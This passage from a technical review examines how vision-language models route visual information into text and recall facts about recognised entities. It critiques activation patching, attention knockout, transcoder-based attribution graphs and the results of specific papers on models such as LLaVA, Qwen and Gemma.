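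This invented model reproduces the recognition results without a backup. Both routes are always active, but one is much weaker. The score would be 0.2 instead of 0.002 if it were calculated from the logit difference, because the swap lowers that difference from 10 to 6 on a scale from 10 to −10. Reporting logits for the recognition swaps would therefore help distinguish a dormant route from a weak one. We could also follow McGrath and colleagues and measure whether the question tokens contribute more to the last position during a block than in an ordinary run, beyond what the automatic increase in their attention weights would produce.

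### Earlier disagreements about the route

The results explain much of the disagreement between the earlier knockout studies, since both could be right about the questions they used. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about objects and found evidence for the direct route. Zhang and colleagues found the text-mediated route with questions that mostly listed possible answers or concerned relations and positions, which are the conditions that favour that route in Qwen3-VL.

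A difference between tasks can't explain all of the disagreement. Salazar and colleagues took their natural recognition questions from Neo and colleagues, who found that LLaVA-1.5 kept only 67% of its performance when they cut off the last position from the object. Qwen3-VL lost nothing on these questions even when the last position was cut off from the whole image. The models seem to differ in how well they perform without the direct route.

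### Where the words hold a position

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also swapped activations between photos and their mirror images, using questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They swapped activations at the image tokens, at all the text tokens, or only at the object words. Swapping at the image tokens had an effect in early layers, and swapping at all the text tokens had an effect in later ones. Swapping at the object words had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers, which suggests that the word "dog" temporarily holds the dog's position before the information moves elsewhere.

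Their measure compares the same three runs but uses the probability of the original answer instead of the new one:

$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{original} - P_{swapped}}{P_{original} - P_{counterfactual}}.$$

The two measures can disagree when a swap damages the model, so it is sensible to report both. Suppose a swap reduces the probability of "left" from 0.90 to 0.10 but raises the probability of "right" only from 0.02 to 0.05, because the model now mostly produces nonsense. If the mirror image reverses the two original probabilities, the belief shift is 0.91 and the restoration score is 0.03. Salazar and colleagues also checked the most likely answer after each swap and found that it was usually one of the two expected answers.

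As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colours in a photo instead of mirroring it. The resulting belief shifts were mostly noise, with values as extreme as −20 and 20. This result offers limited reassurance, because changing the colours hardly affects the answer to a left/right question, so the denominator of the belief shift is close to zero. The raw change in probability would have been a better control.

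They then tried to isolate the position itself. They placed objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, asked "Is there a…?" and saved the activation $\phi(o; i, j)$ at the word for object $o$ when it was in cell $(i, j)$. Subtracting the object's average over all cells, $\bar{\phi}(o)$, and averaging over $N$ objects gives a vector that they call a spatial ID:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{o} \left[ \phi(o; i, j) - \bar{\phi}(o) \right].$$

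The subtraction removes what is specific to a dog or a bottle and should leave only the position. Kang and colleagues suggest that such a vector might exist because each image token contains information about both its content and its place in the grid, and the word "dog" copies some of each when it attends to the tokens covering the dog.

Across 11 VLMs, adding the ID for the opposite side at the object's word reversed the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of 64.6% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%. The difference is good evidence that the ID's direction matters, but the high rate for random vectors shows how disruptive these interventions are. Kang and colleagues describe scaling the ID to five times the length of the activation they add it to in one of their steering tests, which would be a very strong intervention.

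In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B, the IDs at the object words more often encoded the wrong position when the model's answer was wrong. For these questions, the later layers seem to have correctly processed incorrect information. This is only a correlation, and Kang and colleagues call their diagnosis preliminary.

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) used these directions in ten VLMs with seven prompt formats. The directions come from early layers, but patching them changed answers only somewhere between layers 12 and 32. Asking the model to reason in writing changed the route, while prompts that told it to ground its answer in the picture preserved the route through the object words. These results, together with the effect of listing the answers, are a good reason to trace a route with the exact prompt the model will receive in use.

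### Order first, then colour

A swap can also show what kind of information a vector carries, if the two runs are chosen carefully. Cui, Prakash and colleagues did this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. They showed a model three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. The two runs differed in both the colours and the direction in the question.

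Suppose the answer in the original run is the red square on the left, and the answer in the other run is the black square on the right. The original picture has a blue square on the right. The researchers copy the last position's vector from the other run into the original run. If the model still answers "red", the swap did nothing. If it answers "black", the vector carried a colour, and if it answers "blue", the vector carried only the position "third from the left".

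In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, swaps in layers 0–19 left the answer at "red". Swaps in layers 20–22 changed it to "blue", and swaps from layer 23 onward changed it to "black". The last position therefore holds the order of the right square before it holds the colour. All five models in the study showed these three phases, but at different depths.

Cui and colleagues traced the left-right order back to the image encoder. Swapping the left and right strips of the image, including the background, reversed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers until about layer 24, so the model evidently keeps using the image tokens until late in the network.

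To test what the backbone could do alone, the researchers replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour in the centre of an otherwise empty image, and cleared the background. Accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, with 33% expected by chance. Swapping only the squares' own tokens now changed the answer, in layers 11–20, so the backbone had apparently computed the order itself.

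This backup replaces the source of the information, whereas the one Salazar and colleagues describe replaces the route to the answer. In Pixtral-12B it isn't a backup, because the encoder seems to supply little usable order and the backbone computes the order in layers 8–17 even in ordinary runs. Pixtral was right about only 55% of the coloured squares.

Qwen3-VL-8B shows how the architecture can mislead an experimenter. Exchanging the strips in the input image tokens had no effect, while exchanging them from layer 1 onwards reversed the answer. The reason is probably the extra image features that DeepStack adds in the first few layers. (Du and colleagues found that colour depends mainly on the input tokens, so order and colour may enter the backbone at different points.)

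Cui and colleagues also tried to correct errors on natural photos by strengthening the order information at every image token. This fixed 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. However, they chose the best strength for each photo using the right answer. With one strength chosen on other photos, the method fixed 32–38% of errors and random directions fixed 16–19%, on test sets of only 21 and 31 errors. Strengthening the order information still seems to help, but much less than when the strength was chosen for each photo.

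Cui and colleagues appear to support the direct route, and Kang and colleagues the text-mediated one. Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since one asks for a colour and the other for a relation. But a question about the colour of the square on the left involves both a colour and a relation. The model could use the question tokens to identify the square, then read its colour from the image tokens. Cui and colleagues' main experiments do not rule this out, because they swap activations at the image tokens and the last position but not at the question tokens.

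### Inferring use from a conflict

A swap makes the information in the image tokens conflict with that in the question tokens, and the researcher infers which source the model uses from which one determines the answer. Ordinary inputs contain no such conflict. When both sources support "Seattle", the last position might combine them or rely on whichever is clearer. When they conflict, it might use the image for recognition only because the image tokens carry the stronger signal. The result shows which source dominates in a conflict, but concluding that the model reads only that source on ordinary inputs requires a further assumption.

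A gentler test would remove the visual information from the question tokens without adding contradictory information. We could run the model on a noise image, save the question tokens' activations, and copy them into an ordinary run on the Space Needle. If the logit difference for "Seattle" falls, the question tokens were contributing to the answer, even if conflicting information elsewhere in the model would override theirs. The noise image might introduce other problems, so we should repeat the test with a blank image and with activations averaged over many unrelated photos.

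The mixed state is also unusual, since no photo produces the image tokens of one building and the question tokens of another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that activation patching and related methods commonly push models into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. A patch can sometimes work through a parallel path that is normally inactive, although researchers dispute how often this happens. Patching estimates also include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the two runs.

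By this standard, the synthetic pairs are the most trustworthy because the two images in each pair differ in only one feature. Mirroring a photo changes the position of everything in the scene, and each natural recognition pair consists of two entirely different photos. There are also only 61 natural recognition pairs for Qwen3-VL-4B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. For recognition, the control could be a second photo of the same kind of object. If swapping in its image tokens also changes the answer, the change comes from mixing two runs.

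The groups of tokens are also coarse. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers can patch anything from a whole layer to a single neuron. Salazar and colleagues replace the full vector at every position in a group, so they can't tell which word, attention head or MLP carries the information. Kang and colleagues are more specific, since they look at object words.

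Finally, Salazar and colleagues score only one token of the answer, such as "left" or "circle". When they started the answer with "The dog is located at the" or similar words and included those words in the swap, each task kept its usual route. This suggests a few words before the answer have little effect on the route. It doesn't show which route a model uses in a long description, where each new word can draw on the image again and on all the text so far.

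## Tracing routes through features and over longer answers

Swapping every activation at the word "building" can show that LLaVA's answer depends on that word, but not what the vector there represents or which layers use it. A finer method breaks each MLP's output into features that people can label, then traces which features affect which others.

### From neurons to features

A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer with many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers train it to produce the MLP's output from the same input $x$:

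$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is compared with the input to compute the feature's activation, and a decoder vector, which is added to the output in proportion to that activation. This is much like the key-value view of an MLP, except that far fewer pairs are active at a time.

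An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the current method for text models. They run one prompt and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The effect of a source feature $s$ on the input to a later feature $t$ is then simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J \, e_t.$$

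Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ sums over all paths from the source to the target through the frozen attention heads and the running sum at each position. Apart from constant terms, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edge weights.

In an invented example, a "Space Needle" feature at the word "building" has an activation of 4 and connects with a weight of 0.5 to a "Seattle" feature at the last position, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. In a foggy photo, the activation might be only 1. If the attention patterns stayed the same, the weight would too, and the edge would shrink to 0.5. A graph of such features and edges would connect evidence about storage with evidence about routes, because the features describe what the MLP layers compute and the edges describe which features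 feed into which.

The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the graph also contains error nodes, which hold the difference between each MLP's real output and its transcoder's output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path can't be traced back past them.

### Counting six fingers

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, a VLM with 34 backbone layers. The researchers trained one transcoder per layer, each with about 164,000 features, of which at most 48 are active at a time. The training data consisted of 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned images and 72,000 images with questions.

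To build a graph, they took up to ten candidates for the next token, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and ranked features by their influence on those candidates. They considered up to 7,500 features, and added nodes until the nodes covered 80% of the influence and edges until the edges covered 98%. The finished graph usually had fewer than 2,000 features.

People then had to interpret the graph. For each feature, they looked at the images and passages that activated it most, and at maps of where the image encoder was attending. They grouped features that seemed to do the same job and added up the edges between groups. General examples weren't always enough. For a photo of a sea otter, the features became much easier to interpret after the researchers added 30 more sea otter photos.

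One of the circuits explains a familiar mistake, in which Gemma was given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", and answered "5". In the graph, the image tokens activate a feature that represents both the look of a hand and the number five, which raises the score of "5". The model seems to recognise a hand and produce the usual number instead of counting. "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits such as "7" and "1". The graph contained no feature for six objects, although Gemma does have features that respond to groups of three.

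The researchers suggest that the image encoder may not represent the sixth finger strongly enough, or that the backbone may ignore it. The graph can't settle this because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, such graphs show only active features. It would look the same whether other features had suppressed a "six" feature or no such feature existed. A probe for the number of fingers, like the one that found the ostrich's third leg, would be useful here.

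The sea otter graph contains something closer to a stored fact. One active feature corresponds to the Pacific coast from California to Japan, roughly where sea otters live. The prompt asked only what the image showed, so Gemma apparently retrieved a fact about the animal that the answer didn't require. An edge from a "sea otter" feature to this one would be a good candidate for a stored association, but other animals live on that coast too, and people chose the feature's label by looking at examples.

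### Checking the circuit

To test a circuit, the researchers changed the activation of a feature from $z$ to a chosen value $v$ and updated the vector at that position:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\, d.$$

For example, they traced the prompt "This is the planet" with a photo of Mars and again with a photo of Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance and switched on the Earth features from the other graph. Later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth.

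This test is more specific than swapping whole vectors because it changes only selected features. But the researchers ran it on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and they judged the results by eye. The test shows that the circuit works in that version, which may not compute the answer the same way as the original model.

This risk remains even with better transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders in which each feature can contribute to all later layers. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer text model with their largest version, its top next token matched the original's for only half of a set of test prompts. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt being studied, but the two models can still respond differently to a change. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would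 mean the same direction), and the differences grew considerably over later layers.

A stronger check of the Mars circuit would be to make the same change in the original Gemma and measure the logit difference between "Mars" and "Earth" over many photos. Comparing the result with same-sized changes to randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the circuit.

### Visual grounding and hallucination

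In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of transcoders for the same Gemma model, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an MLP's output from the output itself rather than from the MLP's input.

With both tools, they scored how much each image patch contributed to a word in a caption, then removed the top-scoring patches. In the examples they show, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen with the other tool. The paper gives no average over many captions, so it's hard to say how large or consistent this advantage is.

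As a control, the researchers paired photos with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top-scoring patches had almost no effect on the answer, but that would be true of any patches, because the model doesn't need the photo. The attribution graphs for these questions showed few connections between the image and the answer, which is more informative.

They also tested whether a graph's shape can be used to detect a hallucination. They used 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had helped label 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A simple classifier used five properties of each graph, such as the length of its paths and how evenly activation was spread across features.

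| | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the graph | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Random guessing | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The signal is weak. Random guessing should score 0.50 on average, so the 0.55 gives some idea of the noise in such a small test. The most influential property was the distance between a path's first and last tokens, which averaged 69.6 positions for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. This distance might partly reflect answer length, since later words are farther from the image. Damianos and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and don't claim that it competes with detectors that read the output.

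Their features are also less specific than the labels in a graph suggest. Only 4 of the 40,960 features fired for just one token, about half fired for 21–100 different tokens, and 45 fired for every token in the sample. A feature doesn't have to be limited to one token, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy". But a feature that fires for 80 different tokens may well respond to more than its label describes.

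### Why did the model look there?

Freezing attention makes the graph's edges easy to calculate. The graph can then show that information moved from an image token to the last position, but not why the last position attended to that token, which is one of the main questions about a route.

Sometimes a graph leaves out the step that researchers most want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features at the letter B, but not how it had picked that option. The same problem would arise with Qwen3-VL, where listing the possible answers makes the question tokens matter more for recognition. Graphs for prompts with and without the list might show the different routes without explaining what caused the switch.

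Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part for text models. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the product of two vectors, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, b_j \; u_i^{\top} W_{QK} \, v_j + \ldots$$

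The features at the attending position have activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, those at the other position have $b_j$ and $v_j$, and the dots stand for constant and error terms. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended to tokens where a "correct answer" feature was active. Moving this feature to a different option changed which answer the model preferred.

The explanation is still partial. A token can receive more attention because other tokens' scores fell, and the method doesn't pick out those cases automatically. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, propose another way to find out why heads attend where they do, using a single run of the original language model and no substitute. Either method could be useful for VLMs, since whether information takes the direct or text-mediated route depends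 on where the last position attends.

An attribution graph also covers only one prompt and one prediction. "Sea otter" has two tokens, so the VLM researchers needed two graphs for the name alone. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces this problem by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combining the results into one graph per sentence. For whole captions, though, attention knockout is simpler.

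### Following a whole answer

Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extended attention knockout to long answers. They measured the probability of each token in an answer the model had already generated, with and without blocking a connection in nine neighbouring layers.

The obvious overall measure is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. But products exaggerate small changes. Suppose that a block lowers every token's probability by 5%. For an answer of 125 tokens, the average length in their chart questions, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.84%. Saporita and colleagues therefore take the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens:

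$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{\,1/L} - p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}} \times 100\%.$$

Here $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the probabilities of the whole answer before and after the block. In the example, $\Delta$ is −5% regardless of the answer's length.

This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a large change in one word's probability. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.90 to 0.09 in a 20-token caption and nothing else changes, $\Delta$ is about −11%. $\Delta$ would be the same if all 20 tokens had become 11% less likely.

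They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image captioning and on questions about charts and about text in photos. Blocking the text's access to the image had the most effect in the early to middle layers. LLaVA showed the two stages that Zhang and colleagues had found. The other models showed only one, which occurred at the first cross-attention layers in Llama and in the middle of the network in Qwen.

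For captions, blocking the last position's access to the image also had a substantial effect in all three models, even in layers after most of the visual information had entered the text. This effect faded in LLaVA's last layers but lasted longer in the other two models. The result is consistent with Kaduri and colleagues' finding that the prompt tokens hold the gist of a picture but not its details. In captioning, however, the text includes the words generated so far, so visual information carried by the text can pass through the model's own answer.

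Saporita and colleagues mainly used correct answers, but they repeated the test with incorrect answers about text in photos. They found much the same patterns and concluded that the errors don't come from a breakdown in how the models combine images and text. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model that misreads a sign could send the wrong letters along the usual route, and blocking the route would still lower the probability of its answer.

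### Which word to explain

The result also depends on which part of the answer the experimenter measures. Suppose a model writes "This is the Space Needle in Seattle". When it predicts "Seattle", the tower's name is already in the text, so blocking the image at that point may change very little, even though the model presumably needed the image to write "Space". To find the route the model used to identify the building, an experimenter should measure the first word that depends on the building's identity.

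For chart questions, Saporita and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing, then measured how blocking the text from the image affected either the whole response or only the final answer, with the reasoning supplied. The effect on the final answer alone was much smaller, especially in Llama and Qwen. They conclude that the written reasoning contains the information the model needs. In some of their examples, it contains the answer itself, so measuring only the final answer mostly tests whether the model can copy a number. One response gives the value of a bar as 72 and then ends with "FINAL ANSWER: 72".

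They also measured the drop for individual words when they blocked the text from the image. The table gives the words with the largest and smallest drops among those the models used often.

| Model | Captions: largest drops | Captions: smallest drop | Charts: largest drops | Charts: smallest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | that (−81.8%), another (−70.2%) | food (−1.3%) | first (−66.2%), corresponding (−62.3%) | need (−2.0%) |
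| Llama 3.2 | showcasing (−79.5%), setting (−79.2%) | image (−0.3%) | examine (−76.9%), look (−69.9%) | need (−2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | while (−65.5%), setting (−64.8%) | image (−0.6%) | examine (−62.2%), following (−38.6%) | the (−3.1%) |

Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for relations and for steps in reasoning depend strongly on the image, while grammatical words and stock phrases don't. The second claim is convincing, because "image" is easy to predict in "The image depicts", as is "food" after "a plate of".

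The first half is less so. "Examine" doesn't describe anything in a chart, and a model could equally have written "look at". When several wordings are possible, a block may change which one is most likely without removing any information about the picture. Restricting the table to frequent words also leaves out most names of things. One caption describes a toucan, and "toucan" surely depends on the image more than "showcasing" does. As with one-word answers, comparing "toucan" with a plausible wrong word such as "parrot" would be more informative.

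### When blocking the picture improves the answer

Blocking a route usually makes an answer worse, but it can also remove a source of error. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both video and sound. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to describe the visuals and sound in 250 ordinary clips and 250 clips with the soundtrack of an unrelated video. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 against reference captions, and its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings.

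The average score for describing the sound was 60% on ordinary clips and 23% on mismatched ones. In one mismatched clip, the video showed a helicopter, but the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. The model reported a "clear and distinct" helicopter sound.

When Selvakumar and colleagues applied the logit lens to the audio tokens, words for the right sounds often appeared in the last few layers, with a score of 61.4%. This score measures only the share of real sounds that appear among the decoded words, while the 23% score for descriptions also falls when the model invents sounds, so the two aren't directly comparable.

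They then asked the model to describe only what it heard and blocked the generated words from attending to either the audio or the video, nine layers at a time. On mismatched clips, blocking the audio in the last layers cut the score by up to about half, while blocking the video there raised it by about half. On ordinary clips, blocking the audio lowered the score by only about 10%, apparently because the model could infer the sounds from the video. Someone who tested only ordinary clips could conclude that the model hardly uses its audio input.

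Selvakumar and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that visual information suppresses audio information in the late layers. The experiment shows that access to the video made the descriptions worse. But the score would also rise if the descriptions no longer included invented sounds, such as helicopters, even if they included no more of the real ones. Counting invented and correctly reported sounds separately would distinguish these explanations. As in other knockout experiments, part of the effect could also come from the extra attention that the remaining tokens, including the audio tokens, receive.

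The improvement was larger in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and smaller in MiniCPM-o 2.6, where blocking the video helped even on ordinary clips.

To find the source of the bias, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model without audio. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the video and the beginning of each answer, and checked how it ranked the next token Qwen2.5-Omni had chosen. For tokens that described sounds, this choice was among Qwen2.5-VL's top three 85% of the time. The researchers suggest that the preference for vision may come from training dominated by images and text.

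The 85% probably overstates how much the answers depend on vision, because the beginning of an answer may already contain information from the soundtrack. After "a child", for example, a model can predict "speaking" without using the audio. Comparing the first token that names each sound would be fairer.

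## Diagnosing a model that recognises an entity but misses a fact about it

Some VLMs can name a building in a photo and answer a question about it when the user types its name, but give a wrong answer when the same question refers to the photo. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured this failure in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They showed each model photos of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, kept the ones it named correctly, and then asked factual questions about them. On the 925 entities that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised, its accuracy was 45.3% when the question contained the name and 27.6% when the question referred to the photo. Qwen2-VL had a much smaller gap, 47.6% against 43.3%.

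When asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a photo, models often named the person in the photo instead. They had evidently recognised the person but had not gone on to identify the relative.

The gap also appears in newer models. Nikandrou and colleagues found that models scored about 8 to 28 points lower when questions about cultural concepts used photos instead of text alone, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. But those drops probably include many concepts that the models did not recognise.

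### Three explanations for a wrong city

Suppose LLaVA gives the wrong city for a photo of the Space Needle. It may have no stored link between the tower and Seattle, it may not recognise the tower, or it may recognise the tower too late to use the link. Two further questions narrow this down:

| Explanation | "Which city is the Space Needle in?" | Photo: "What is this building called?" |
|---|---|---|
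| The fact is not stored | Wrong | Right |
| The model doesn't recognise the tower | Right | Wrong |
| The tower's identity arrives too late | Right | Right |

Lateness matters because the model runs through its layers only once for each token it predicts. If the model looks up Seattle in layers 2–6 but the tower's identity only becomes available in layer 15, those earlier layers have already run. But the last row of the table would look the same if the identity never reached the right positions, so we can't tell from the answers alone that timing is the problem.

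In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues call this a two-hop problem. The model must first identify the entity in the picture, then recall the fact about it. Their study works well as a procedure for diagnosing the failure, although each step leaves some uncertainty.

### Comparing the model with its language backbone

Venhoff and colleagues took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each. They first asked the VLM to name the entity and discarded the image if the VLM got the name wrong. They then asked the VLM the factual question with the image, and asked its language backbone the same question with the entity's name in place of the image. They continued until each of 14 VLMs had answered 1,000 valid questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight of them. The last two columns come from a later test in which the models reasoned in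 writing.

| VLM | Backbone, given the name | VLM, given the photo | Backbone with reasoning | VLM with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

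(Gemma 3 and GPT-4o have no separate backbone, so their rows apparently compare text and photos in the same model.)

Eleven of the 14 VLMs did worse than their backbones. The LLaVA models lost 11–18 points. Some of the other gaps were only two or three points, which could be chance with 1,000 questions. Scale didn't remove the problem, since the 124-billion-parameter Pixtral Large fell from 68% to 56%.

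This comparison can't rule out forgetting. Training on images also changes the backbone's weights, so a VLM may have lost facts that the original language model still has. The comparison also uses the wrong language model for LLaVA-1.5, because the paper lists Llama 2 chat models as the backbones instead of Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Cohen and colleagues' test avoids both problems because it gives the name and the photo to the same VLM. LLaVA-1.5-7B still had a gap of almost 18 points on that test, so forgetting isn't the whole explanation.

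### Locating the lookup

To find out where the models retrieve facts, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing. They chose 100 questions that the model had answered correctly and added noise to the tokens that identify the entity, which are the name tokens for a backbone and the image tokens for a VLM. They adjusted the noise for each model so that it changed the output by a similar amount across models.

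Instead of restoring activations one at a time, they computed a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. For each attention or MLP output at layer $l$ and position $t$, the score is

$$a_l(t) = \left|\, G_l(t) \cdot \left( H_l^{clean}(t) - H_l^{corrupted}(t) \right) \right|.$$

$H$ is the activation and $G$ is the gradient, taken in the corrupted run, of the difference between the clean and corrupted output distributions. A high score means restoring the activation should have a large effect. Because the score uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the effect would move the output toward the clean one or away from it.

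In every backbone, two sites had high scores: the early layers at the entity's name, and the middle to late layers at the last position. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' results for text models. When given a photo, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had high scores at the same two sites, but the three LLaVA models tested (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE) had them only at the late site.

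The LLaVA models therefore don't seem to use the backbone's early lookup for photos. However, the researchers traced only questions that the models answered correctly, so they observed the missing early site only in successes. The cause of the models' failures is inferred from that.

### When the entity becomes readable

The next step is to check whether the entity's identity is available when the early layers run. Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to recognise 50 kinds of object from ImageNet, using the average activation over the question tokens. In the LLaVA models, the probes did badly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well at every layer.

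This matches the pattern of accuracy well, but it covers only five models, which differ in many other ways. The probes also had only about ten training photos per class, and telling ImageNet's objects apart is a different task from recognising one particular tower. More importantly, the probes read the question tokens, so they show when the identity reaches those tokens, but it may have been present at the image tokens much earlier.

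Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the entity in a photo, but replaced the image tokens' activations with those from a photo of a different entity. The model mostly named the second entity when the swap came before layer 20, and mostly didn't when it came later. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, the change came at layers 17 and 24. All three models have 32 layers, so decisive information was still moving from the image tokens to the question tokens or the last position after the midpoint.

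A second experiment froze the image tokens' activations from an early layer until about layer 20. If a model could still name the entity, the early activations already contained enough information to identify it. One version of LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the entities when the freeze began at the first layer.

The gap between text and photo was no smaller for entities identified early, although it should have been if a slow first hop causes the failure. In the CLIP version of LLaVA-MORE, the gap was 18.2 points for entities that the model could identify from image activations before layer 5, and 15.4 points for the rest. In the version with a different image encoder, SigLIP, the gaps were 18.3 and 17.0 points. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may exist early but not reach the question tokens in time.

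Alternatively, the early image tokens may contain the right information in a form that only later layers can use. Later layers can still identify the entity from these tokens when they are frozen. Either way, late recognition is only one possible explanation. The delay could also be in moving the entity's identity to the question tokens or in converting it into a form the lookup can use.

Venhoff and colleagues favour the last of these, because the projected image vectors in LLaVA are almost at right angles to the backbone's word vectors, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.06–0.08. The image vectors may still be meaningful to the backbone. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with the vectors of words in context, instead of isolated word vectors, and finds descriptive matches even at layer 0.

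The two hops also need not happen in strict order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in text-only models, information needed for a later step can become readable at the last token earlier than expected from the order of the steps.

### Supplying the missing lookup

If the LLaVA models fail because they skip the early lookup, supplying its result should help. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on 100 questions per model that the VLM had answered wrongly and the backbone correctly:

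1. They ran the backbone on the question with the entity's name and saved the outputs of its early MLPs at the name.
2. They used gradients to estimate where in the VLM's input these outputs would do most to produce the backbone's answer, since a photo has no tokens for the name.
3. They copied the outputs into the VLM at that place and checked whether it now answered correctly.

This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to a random place corrected 16%. Back-patching, which copies the VLM's own image activations from later layers into earlier ones and runs the model again, corrected 13%. (In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, activations from layers 6–16 went into layers 1–11.)

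The result shows that the rest of the VLM can use the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the failure, because those outputs may already contain the answer. When the backbone processes the name "Space Needle", its early MLPs may add "Seattle", in which case the same patch would help even a VLM that no longer stored the fact. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one, which probably inflates the 35% somewhat.

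A cleaner test would supply the entity without the fact. We could run the VLM on the typed name, save the vector that enters the lookup layers, and copy it into the run on the photo, so that the VLM's own MLPs have to retrieve the city. If the VLM then answered correctly, its weights must still hold the fact. The vector should come from a layer before any city can be read from it. As a control, copying in a vector for the Eiffel Tower should change the answer to "Paris".

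Back-patching is a closer test of the delay because it adds nothing from outside the VLM. It worked better in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), where it closed an average of about a third of the performance gap between text and images on tasks such as counting and arithmetic in Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3. The low figure for factual recall in LLaVA could mean that timing explains only part of the failure, or that activations from later layers don't work well in earlier ones.

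### Writing the name before the answer

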